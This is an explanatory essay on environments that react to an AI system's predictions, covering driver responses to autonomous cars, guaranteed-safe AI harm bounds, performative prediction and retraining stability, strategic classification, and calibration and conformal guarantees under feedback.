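# Environments that react to an AI's predicted actions: limits on forecasting and on bounding harm

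## Passive, reflexive and strategic environments

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. When an app predicts a traffic jam, drivers leave that road, and if enough of them leave, the jam forms somewhere else. A storm, by contrast, follows the same course whatever the weather service forecasts. Anyone who forecasts what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will cause, or promises that it will cause little harm, needs to know which of these situations applies, because the methods that work for storms assume that the forecast has no effect on the outcome.

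Traffic researchers call it "overreaction" when an app publishes a prediction, drivers act on it, and their choices make it false. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) reviews the work on this effect, which first appeared in models and simulations and has since been observed in real networks with routing apps. In one simulation with two routes, drivers would have done best if each had picked either road with equal probability, but all the cars crowded onto one road and later onto the other. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) derived the same swinging between highways from a mathematical model and found that slowing how quickly travellers react can steady it. Part of the problem is that the travel times on the screen describe a road as it was some minutes ago and leave out what other app users are about to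 do, as *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) points out. In that paper's model, the congestion goes away if only a fraction of drivers can see the information.

A passive environment's behaviour does not depend on any forecast of the AI or on knowledge of its policy, which is the rule, possibly randomised, by which the AI chooses actions from what it observes. A passive environment can still react to the actions themselves. A bridge sags under a self-driving truck, for example, but it would sag just as far if nobody had known the truck was coming. A reflexive environment changes its behaviour in response to a forecast or a deployed system, with or without intent. A strategic environment is a reflexive one whose members choose their responses to serve their own goals.

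Two hypothetical cases in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) show how intent separates strategic environments from merely reflexive ones. In a hospital that adopts diagnostic AI, junior radiologists learn to spot what the software detects, while senior ones lose unassisted skill from lack of practice and catch fewer of the errors that the software misses. Nobody there is trying to get anything out of the software, so the hospital is reflexive but not strategic. In the other case, the environment is strategic because rival booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations and the restaurants' own systems overbook in response.

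### What the environment reacts to

Drivers who use routing apps react to a published forecast. The publisher can limit this reaction by withholding the forecast, making it less precise or showing it to fewer people. Even if an AI system publishes nothing, people who watch its behavior for long enough learn its policy.

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, studied this in a driving simulator. They fitted a "response map", a function from the autonomous car's behavior to the human driver's acceleration. People's responses differed significantly depending on whether the car's policy was to yield, refuse to yield or respond to them, so no single description of how humans drive around an autonomous car covers every policy.

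Data from real roads point the same way, though less clearly. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 short recordings from cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company. They found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 of a human driver cutting in ahead of another human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the others. Most of the difference remained after matching the two groups for speed (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

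There are reasons to interpret this cautiously. Gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1% of cut-ins compared with 14.4%, and in 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of it the gap was not closing at the moment of entry. Waymo's cars also leave more room ahead, which makes space for a cut-in regardless of what other drivers think of them. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that observational data cannot easily separate the effect of this extra room from other drivers' intent.

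They offer two explanations. Some drivers may know that the car will not contest the gap and take it on purpose, which is a strategic response in the terms above. Others may have come to feel, without thinking about it, that it is safe to cut in front of a car that brakes so smoothly, which is a reflexive response. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting next month's gaps, but it matters more once engineers change the car, because a driver who wants to gain a place will look for whatever advantage the new policy allows.

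Other studies complicate the picture:

- *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) recounts earlier work in which drivers behaved differently only when they could recognise the automated vehicle by sight. It also describes a field test with 18 participants, who accepted smaller gaps around automated vehicles but showed no significant difference in how they followed them.
- *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports a dispute over the cause, with some researchers holding that reactions depend on people's trust in the technology and not on how the car really drives. If they are right, one well-publicised crash could change the reaction while the software stayed the same.
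- Even the direction of some effects is in doubt. The same 2024 paper cites findings of less volatile driving behind automated vehicles, whereas Alhuraish and colleagues cite a finding of more.

An environment can also react to an action before the system takes it. Alhuraish and colleagues cite Millard-Ball's 2018 game-theoretic argument that if a car always yields, other road users do best to take the gap every time. They cut in before the car brakes because they expect it to brake. They could do this on the first day, without ever having watched the car, if they had read the manual or had a good enough simulation. People's behavior now can therefore depend on what a policy would do in a situation that has never come up and so isn't in any driving log.

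*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats such cases as "Newcomblike problems". The name comes from a thought experiment in which a predictor sets rewards based on what it expects someone to choose. These problems are difficult for reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial, error and reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 result of Bell and co-authors about agents that learn how much reward each action brings. When rewards or transitions depend on the policy itself, such agents can settle only on a policy that still looks best after the environment has adjusted to it, and they may never reach the best policy available.

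### What a guaranteed-safe system would guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most explicit proposal for quantifying harm before deployment. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen in the world after each output of the AI. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the AI system against the specification and produces a proof or some other quantitative assurance.

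The most important assurance for this subject is an upper bound on harm probability, the probability that a stated harmful event occurs within a stated time. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind a funding programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives the typical form: if condition A holds at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a certain range. Because the statement includes both times, a bound for one week is a different claim from a bound for ten years.

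Such a bound is only as reliable as the world model it is based on. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues formalize the world model as a function m(s, a) that takes a state of the world s and an action a, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The policy is not an input. This omission doesn't matter in a passive environment, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action, but it may matter in a reflexive one. Other drivers can treat two cars differently, even when both take the same action in the same traffic, if they have learned to expect different things of them.

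The guaranteed-safe AI framework leaves room for modelling human reactions. A modeller can include other people's beliefs about the AI in the state s, or list a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the verifier to check every one, an approach known as adversarial nondeterminism. The proposal also asks that the world model cover all relevant future effects of the system and its environment and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. But somebody has to specify how those beliefs form, or how wide the set of behaviours must be, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate.

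*Safeguarded AI* calls for early applications that are "predictable in principle", meaning that they are not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions. This is a good test for weather, but it does not exclude systems that react to forecasts. The programme's candidate areas range from aircraft flight dynamics to supply chains and transport, where people change their plans when they hear a forecast.

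### A million safe miles

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues themselves give a clear example of the problem. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, one may conclude that its failure rate in the same domain is probably below one per million miles.

A million miles without a failure is fairly weak evidence that a car fails less than once per million miles. If failures were independent and occurred at a rate of exactly one per million miles, the car would have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. At 95% confidence, the same test supports an upper bound of only about three failures per million miles. But this is a sampling problem, and more miles would fix it.

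They also raise a difficulty that more miles of the same kind would not fix. Human drivers may grow more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and the assessment might then no longer hold. As an illustration, suppose that during testing another driver cuts in dangerously close once every 1,000 miles, and the car mishandles one in 10,000 of these cut-ins. The car fails once per 10 million miles and will very likely pass its test. Suppose drivers later learn that the car always gives way. They now cut in every 100 miles and leave less room, so the car mishandles one cut-in out of 1,000. It now fails once per 100,000 miles, a hundred times as often, even though its software has not changed.

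The growth in aggressive cut-ins depends on the driving policy being certified, unlike the ordinary changes over time that safety engineers already expect. Winters differ, cities rebuild junctions and drivers buy heavier cars whichever autonomous car the regulator approves, so an engineer can measure these changes on any fleet, including ordinary human traffic, and correct the estimate. Data from a more assertive car, or from human drivers, do not measure the growth in cut-ins, because other people were responding to different driving when the data were collected.

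The Waymo study gives a small example of this. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that motion planners add a buffer of at least 2 metres, to match the shift in gaps they found. But a car with that buffer has a different policy, and the 7.58-metre median describes how people behaved around cars with the old one. Researchers would have to put the new car on the road to find out whether the extra room makes up for the shorter gaps or leads people to leave even shorter ones.

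Even a test of exactly the right policy can mislead. Testing a few hundred self-driving cars among drivers who have rarely encountered one does not show what will happen when those drivers encounter one every day. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest deploying systems for finite periods and verifying them again before each renewal, which at least limits how long an outdated estimate stays in use.

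### The assumption of indifference

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the million-mile problem reflects how AI research as a whole models the environment, as a generator of observations "indifferent to what the agent does". In the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, a function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and P stays fixed whatever policy the agent follows. After deployment, people, institutions and other algorithms watch the system and adapt. The transition probabilities then depend on the system's policy π and are better written P_π(s′ | s, a), even though the laws of physics have not changed. A related notion in machine learning is the distribution map, which takes a deployed model to the data that its deployment produces.

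Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting difference between historical performance and performance in use the train-test-deploy gap. They expect it to widen as systems become more capable, because the harder a system exploits a regularity in past behaviour, the more reason others have to abandon that behaviour. They allow that the gap could stay within bounds for weakly capable systems.

They argue that trying to predict the adaptations too does not solve the problem, because nobody can observe beforehand how people will respond to a capable system at full scale. No such system, they note, has operated among people who know that it exists. They add that people also respond to forecasts of their behaviour, so making a forecast is itself a strategic action.

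This argument is supported by scenarios and some formal work, not by measurement. It also seems too strong in one respect, because developers can release a system gradually and watch what happens. The Waymo recordings are evidence of this kind, although they show only the response so far, not where it will end. The argument is also a bigger problem for prediction than for safety bounds, because a bound can hold for whichever response occurs without anyone having to predict it.

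Anyone certifying a system before release faces the question of whether the environment's reaction shortens the predictability horizon, the longest time ahead for which a forecast or harm bound stays within a stated tolerance. It does not necessarily do so. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* recounts findings that automated vehicles influenced human drivers in ways that made traffic steadier and lowered crash risk, and steadier traffic should be easier to forecast.

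When people react to an AI's predicted actions, a bound on the harm it could cause may have to come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For a self-driving car, a bound that covers everything other drivers could do would hold however they adapted, but it would rarely be low, because a driver bent on a collision can usually cause one. A bound based on what drivers will probably do can be low, but it can fail if they change their behavior in response to the car.

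## How deploying a model changes the data it was tested on

When a deployed model becomes less accurate, engineers usually retrain it on newer data. This works well if the world changed for reasons unrelated to the model. But if people have adapted to the model, as when drivers learn that an autonomous car always gives way, they will adapt to the retrained model too, and the newer data will also become outdated. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which this cycle stops. Its framework covers both reflexive and strategic environments.

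### The distribution map

A model here is a prediction rule with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss function scores each prediction against what happened, with lower scores for better predictions. Ordinary machine learning looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on data from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with the distribution map, so that each model θ has its own data distribution, D(θ). The performative risk of a model is its average loss on its own data:

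PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss and z is one data point, such as a loan applicant's details and whether the applicant repaid. Changing θ changes both the model's predictions and the people it makes them about.

A model can therefore be "best" in two ways. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data its own deployment produces, so a developer who retrains on those data gets the same model back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest risk when each candidate is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. A developer can check stability by retraining on the data at hand and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is harder to check because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a developer generally can't tell from one model's deployment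 data how another model would perform once deployed.

A stable model may not exist. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon studied a simpler version of this problem when they asked whether a public forecast could come true despite the reactions to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's argument with a graph that has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, its curve runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, so it must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. A forecast at that point comes true after publication. The argument provides no way to find the point, and in practice developers mostly retrain and hope to reach it.

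The distribution map D(θ) also assumes that the data depend only on which model is running, so the same model must produce the same data next year as it does today. Drivers who slowly get used to a car don't fit this assumption, unless D(θ) stands for the behaviour they eventually settle into.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call the retraining cycle repeated risk minimization: deploy a model, collect the data it produces, fit the best model for those data, and deploy that one. They proved that the cycle converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where the three symbols have these meanings:

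- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, meaning how far the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one into the other.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, the least amount by which the loss curve bends upwards as the parameters vary. A steep bowl has a large γ, and a trough with a flat bottom has a γ of zero.
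- β is the smoothness of the loss, a cap on how much its slope can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

The proof bounds how much each retraining can change the model, given the size of the previous change. Suppose the latest retraining moved the parameters by a distance Δ. The data distribution then moves by at most εΔ, which changes the slope of the loss curve at any point by at most βεΔ. Because the curvature is at least γ, this moves the curve's lowest point by at most (εβ/γ)Δ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before, and the model converges to the stable point at a geometric rate.

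Suppose an analyst publishes a single-number forecast θ, and the outcome then averages 10 + rθ. Each round, the analyst refits the forecast to the latest outcomes, using squared error as the loss. For this loss, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges whenever the sensitivity, |r|, is below 1.

With r = −0.5, the analyst first forecasts 10, using data from before anyone reacted. The outcome then averages 5, so the analyst forecasts 5 next. Each new forecast equals the previous average outcome, so the forecasts continue with 7.5 and 6.25 and settle at 6.67, each half as far from that value as the one before.

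With r = −1.2, the predictions run 10, −2, 12.4, −4.88, and the swings keep widening. There is a fixed point at 4.55, and an analyst who published exactly that number would be right on average. From any other starting point, each retraining overcorrects, putting the next prediction on the other side of the fixed point and 20% farther away. Anyone who knows r can calculate the whole sequence in advance, so it isn't chaotic.

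Perdomo and colleagues show that the threshold can't be raised without further assumptions, because for any γ and β there is a problem with sensitivity at or above γ/β in which retraining never converges. Convergence also isn't guaranteed without strong convexity. In another of their examples, the loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond.

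In a third example, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half. No stable model exists, and retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Such jumps occur in practice wherever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some value. It cites data from Wisconsin public schools in which the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff.

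### A stable model need not be the best one

When r = −0.5, the stable forecast of 6.67 is also optimal, provided the forecast shifts only the average outcome and not the scatter around it. The analyst's only errors at that forecast come from the scatter.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction shifts the true probability in the direction predicted. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the results for illustrative values μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 when X is +1.

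| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Frequency of heads after deployment | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points but has the lowest loss. Its more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Only the stable model is calibrated here, meaning its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

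Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to lower performative risk. A developer can fit current conditions better, which they call learning, or shift people towards conditions where prediction is easier, which they call steering. The move from the stable to the optimal coin model lowers risk entirely by steering, because the new model fits the old data worse but its effect on the coin more than makes up for that. A developer who trains a system to minimise performative risk therefore partly rewards it for making people more predictable.

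### People who change their features at a cost

Loan applicants gain from a favourable credit score, and some will change what the bank sees in order to get one. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters studied this situation in *Strategic Classification* (2016). The bank deploys a classifier, and an applicant with features x then presents the features x′ that give the greatest benefit after subtracting the cost of changing x into x′. Game theorists call this a best response, the action that serves someone best given what others do.

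Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of their framework, in which D(θ) is the distribution of applicants after everyone has responded. The bank moves first and the applicants respond, and the best classifier for a bank that foresees these responses is the performatively optimal model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also includes adversarial attacks in the framework, since an attacker, like an applicant, tries to get a different prediction by changing the input as little as possible.

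To test retraining against such applicants, Perdomo and colleagues built a credit-scoring simulation. They used a public dataset's records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and the simulated applicants could alter three: the share of their credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The bank used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. Applicants wanted a lower predicted risk, but each change carried a penalty that grew with the square of its size. Under those assumptions, an applicant shifts each alterable feature by ε times the weight the bank puts on it. This doesn't change the applicant's real likelihood of default.

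Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε, the strength of applicants' response to the model, was small, and diverged when it was large. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 satisfied the theoretical condition. At that value, if the bank gave a feature a weight of 1, applicants would move it by only a hundredth of a standard deviation.

But retraining can also converge when the condition isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues ran a second version in which the bank adjusted its model a little each round instead of refitting it completely. That method has a stricter condition, which none of the values they tried met, but it still converged for the small values. So retraining may still succeed when a developer can't verify the condition, though nothing guarantees it.

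The applicants' features are real, but a formula generates their reactions. The simulation shows what retraining does if people respond according to that formula, but provides no evidence of how strongly actual borrowers respond.

### Measuring the response on a search engine

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured real reactions to an algorithm, with Google Shopping as its case study. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. The dispute was partly about how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page.

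The team wrote a browser extension that randomly reordered results each time a participant searched. Over five months it collected about 57,000 everyday queries from more than 80 people. Moving Google's first result down one place cut clicks on it by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension combined a lower rank with advertisements or shopping boxes, the first result lost 66% of its clicks, averaged over queries where such elements naturally appear. Rank had a larger effect on Bing, but that estimate is less certain because participants made few searches there.

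Reordering the results changed what people clicked, so their clicks did not depend only on settled preferences. The size of the effect matters when training a ranking model on clicks, because the most-clicked result may have received many of its clicks because of where the previous model placed it. *An engine not a camera* treats the measured effect as a lower bound on "performative power", roughly the largest average change in users' outcomes that a platform could cause by switching to another available algorithm. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced the concept and applied it to earlier data on search advertising. In those data, an advertisement in the first slot received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than one in the second slot, an increase of 21%.

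The experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues supports a causal conclusion because the order of the results was randomized, but it measures only how searchers immediately responded. The extension changed only what its users saw, so website owners had nothing to react to. In the terms of the previous section, the searchers formed a reflexive environment. A lasting change to Google's ranking would also create a strategic one, because owners would redesign their pages to regain their positions.

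### Retraining under weaker conditions

Few developers could show that their deployed systems meet ε < γ/β, and systems with cutoffs cannot meet it. Farina and Perdomo remove every restriction on the distribution map by letting the developer randomise among several models.

Farina and Perdomo's method relies on online learning algorithms, which update a model after every round. The regret of such an algorithm is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the data are. They proved that if a developer deploys the models that a no-regret algorithm produces, and afterwards draws one of them at random for each prediction, the mixture is performatively stable to within the average regret. This means that, on average over the data the mixture produces, no single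 model would do better by more than that amount.

The proof is short because no-regret guarantees already hold against an opponent who picks each round's data after seeing the model. A population that reacts to a model is at worst such an opponent, so the guarantees apply even if the developer doesn't know how the population reacts.

Retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest round, is a familiar no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses. In the example where retraining alternates between 1 and 0, this brings the forecasts to one half. It also stabilizes the illustrative case with r = −1.2, where the forecasts now run 10, 4, 4.4, 4.48 and approach 4.55. Old data stabilize the forecasts by slowing the analyst's reactions, much as slower reactions by travellers stabilized the routing model of Bianchin and Pasqualetti.

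Randomising is hard to avoid in general. A single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, finding it can be computationally intractable when εβ/γ is clearly above 1, according to a 2026 result by Anagnostides and co-authors that Farina and Perdomo cite.

This retraining requires many deployments, which are often scarcer than data. A second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Its procedure finds a stable mixture in roughly d·log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε here is the permitted error. The paper also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. For example, with 10 parameters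 and a permitted error of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Under the older guarantee for general convex losses, the error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so reaching the same error would take about 10,000 deployments.

If the original retraining condition holds, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the new procedure's mixture to get a single stable model, and use it instead of randomising among them.

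These improvements are large for small models but help less with large neural networks, which can have billions of parameters and whose losses aren't convex. It also matters for safety that each of the 46 deployments releases a model whose effects nobody has yet observed.

The original framework is also limited because it attributes every change in the data to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines the model's effect with outside drift, such as seasons, new policies and market forces. At round t, a share α of the data comes from an outside distribution that does not depend on the model, and the remaining 1 − α comes from D(θ). Both α and the outside distribution may vary over time.

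Retraining is more stable when part of the population ignores the model. If α is the smallest share that does so over the period, the convergence condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). In the case with r = −1.2, suppose 30% of the data come from people who never react and whose outcomes average 10. The effective response weakens to −0.84, and the forecasts settle at about 5.43 instead of diverging.

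When outside causes make the data drift, the stable model moves too. Lee and Zrnic bound the extra loss from retraining by a quantity that grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining works when drift is slow but can't keep up when it is fast and erratic, even if people barely react to the model.

### Stability does not mean low harm

Convergence doesn't establish that a system is safe, or even that its predictions are good, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a version of their example with illustrative numbers, θ can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the data point z equals 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Here γ and β are both 1, so the retraining condition holds. Each round multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so retraining converges to the worst model available.

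Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other. In this example that distance is 15, but every model in the range is within 10 of the stable one, so the result rules out none of them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution map first and then choosing the model that does best on the estimate. That requires either trying out different models on people or already knowing enough about how they react.

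Even a model with low loss can do a lot of damage, because the loss usually measures only prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time at the ordinary rate and 20% at the higher rate. A bank that predicts 20% and charges the higher rate will see 20% default, so retraining won't change its model. A bank that predicted 10% and charged the ordinary rate would be just as accurate, with half the defaults.

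Performative optimality doesn't solve this either. A bank that could raise its borrowers' default rate from 20% to 95% would improve its score under squared loss, because defaults would be easier to predict.

Bounding harm therefore requires defining it separately and estimating it on D(θ) for the model that will run. If the distribution map is stateless, freezing the model is enough, even if the model isn't stable, because all later data then come from the same distribution and estimating harm becomes an ordinary sampling problem. Stability is useful mainly because it gives the developer less reason to change the model, which would invalidate the estimate.

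The estimate also has to come from people who react to the model as its eventual users will. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a developer can infer about all potential users from existing ones when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. This could happen with a pilot fleet of autonomous cars if drivers in the test district came to behave as the software predicts while drivers elsewhere learned to exploit the software.

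## Whether forecasts and statistical guarantees stay valid once people act on them

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast can act on it and make it false. For example, if traders hear that prices will fall in spring, they may sell in winter and make prices fall early. A forecast that fails this way is called self-negating. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believe it, as when depositors hear that a bank will fail and cause the failure by rushing to withdraw their money.

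Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Herbert Simon and the other, *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani. Both used the fixed-point argument from the previous section: if the outcome responds continuously to the published forecast, at least one forecast comes true even after everyone has reacted to it.

Philosophers still disputed this argument decades later, for example in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982). One objection is that the number of voters is a whole number, so a vote share can't vary continuously. This hardly matters if a million voters each react at a different forecast, because the outcome then moves in steps of a millionth, and some forecast will be off by at most a millionth. It matters much more if many voters react at the same cutoff, because a small change in the forecast can then shift the outcome by a large amount.

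*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also studies a model of an economy whose traders face uncertainty. It finds that even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### An event with no correct forecast

No forecast is right if the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half, as in an example from the previous section. Suppose a company's management gives in to its workers when the published probability of a strike is 0.5 or higher, and the workers strike otherwise.

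A forecaster who alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 does better. Strikes follow every forecast of 0.49 and no forecast of 0.51, so they happen half the time, which matches the average forecast. Someone who checks all forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55 together will therefore find them calibrated, but someone who checks the 0.49 forecasts separately will not.

Even absurd forecasts pass a coarse enough test. A forecaster who alternates between 0 and 1 is wrong every time, yet the average forecast matches the overall frequency of strikes. According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the 1954 papers required only that these two averages match.

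Perdomo's own standard is stricter. A test is a function c(x, p) that gives each case a weight, depending on its features x and the forecast p. With y as the outcome, a predictor passes the test if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted error. One test might give a weight of 1 to job seekers under 30 and 0 to everyone else, which checks whether the forecasts are right on average for the young. A predictor that passes every test in a chosen collection is multicalibrated.

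Perdomo proved that a developer can always efficiently find a randomised predictor that is multicalibrated on the outcomes its own forecasts influence. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, and no faster rate is possible even when forecasts have no influence. The theorem doesn't require people's reactions to change smoothly with the forecast, so the reactions may jump at a cutoff.

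One suitable algorithm is K29, which Vovk and co-authors published in 2005. For each possible forecast, it adds up the errors in past cases, giving more weight to cases with similar features and forecasts. It then chooses a forecast at which these weighted errors cancel out. If there is none, it forecasts 1 when past outcomes have on balance been higher than forecast and 0 when they have been lower. The next error then can't reinforce the accumulated ones, whatever the outcome is. After n rounds the developer has n prediction rules and draws one at random for each new case.

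Like the no-regret guarantees in the previous section, this one holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast first. But it can require a lot of data. For 100 tests at 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula bounds the error at about 0.21 after 10,000 observations and about 0.02 after a million.

The tests in this version must vary continuously with the forecast, so they can't separate forecasts just below 0.5 from those just above it. In *From Fairness to Infinity*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024) developed a randomised algorithm that can handle tests with sharp boundaries. The algorithm would not help with the strike, because the workers and managers react to the published number, and a strike follows a forecast of 0.49 however the forecaster arrived at it.

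Perdomo's theorem also assumes that forecasts change only outcomes. It doesn't cover loan applicants who alter their features to get a better score.

### Calibrated and uninformative

A multicalibrated predictor can still be almost useless. In Perdomo's example, the true probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test to within an error as small as the forecaster likes.

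But this predictor always gives a probability of about 50%, so it explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its average squared loss is about 0.25, which is almost the highest performative risk possible here. If a forecaster published 0, the event would happen 1% of the time, and if they published 1, it would happen 99% of the time, so either forecast would have an average loss of only 0.01.

All three forecasters are within about a percentage point of the truth. If the event is an accident, which forecast they publish matters far more than how well calibrated it is, because publishing 0 leads to an accident rate of 1% and publishing 1 leads to 99%.

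### Prediction sets and the people who react to them

Developers often give a range instead of a probability, such as "this trip will take between 28 and 52 minutes". Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to such ranges. Suppose an app has predicted the length of 99 trips outside its training data. The developer sorts the errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 12 minutes, so for the next trip the app gives its prediction plus or minus 12 minutes.

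If the next trip comes from the same process as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true travel time, and this probability is called the coverage. The method works with any model, though a poor model produces wide ranges.

The argument fails if the 99 trips took place before drivers could see the predictions. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, tested this on public credit data, with simulated applicants who adjusted their features to the model. As the manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of ranges based on historical data fell well below the 90% target. Retraining the model and then calibrating the ranges on fresh data kept coverage close to 90% but made the ranges much wider.

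A developer can therefore restore coverage by deploying the model, collecting new data and recalculating the ranges. Like the harm estimates in the previous section, these ranges stay valid until the developer retrains the model or people's reactions change. But this method provides no guarantee before deployment.

Mahrous and Di Pietro study coverage at equilibrium, meaning on the data that a performatively stable model produces. They define the sensitivity L as the largest change in the probability of any event per unit of change in the model, whereas the sensitivity in the previous section measured how far data points move. Their definition suits coverage because "the range contains the true outcome" is an event, so its probability changes by at most L times the change in the model.

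For a yes-or-no outcome, a prediction set can contain "yes", "no" or both. A set with both answers is always right but gives no information about the outcome. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that if L is 1 or more, no procedure with a limited amount of data can guarantee both the desired coverage at equilibrium and an informative set in every such environment.

### The two-environment proof

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, the model publishes a probability of "yes". In the upward environment, the true probability is slightly higher than the published one, say by one percentage point, up to a maximum of 99%. In the downward environment, it is lower by the same amount, down to a minimum of 1%. The sensitivity is 1 in both, because changing the forecast by one point changes the outcome's probability by at most one point.

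If the model publishes 50%, "yes" happens 51% of the time in the upward environment and 49% of the time in the downward one. Retraining then moves the forecast by one point per round, until it reaches 99% in the upward environment and 1% in the downward one. At these equilibria, the only informative prediction set with 90% coverage is "yes" in the upward environment and "no" in the downward one, so the developer has to find out which environment the model is in.

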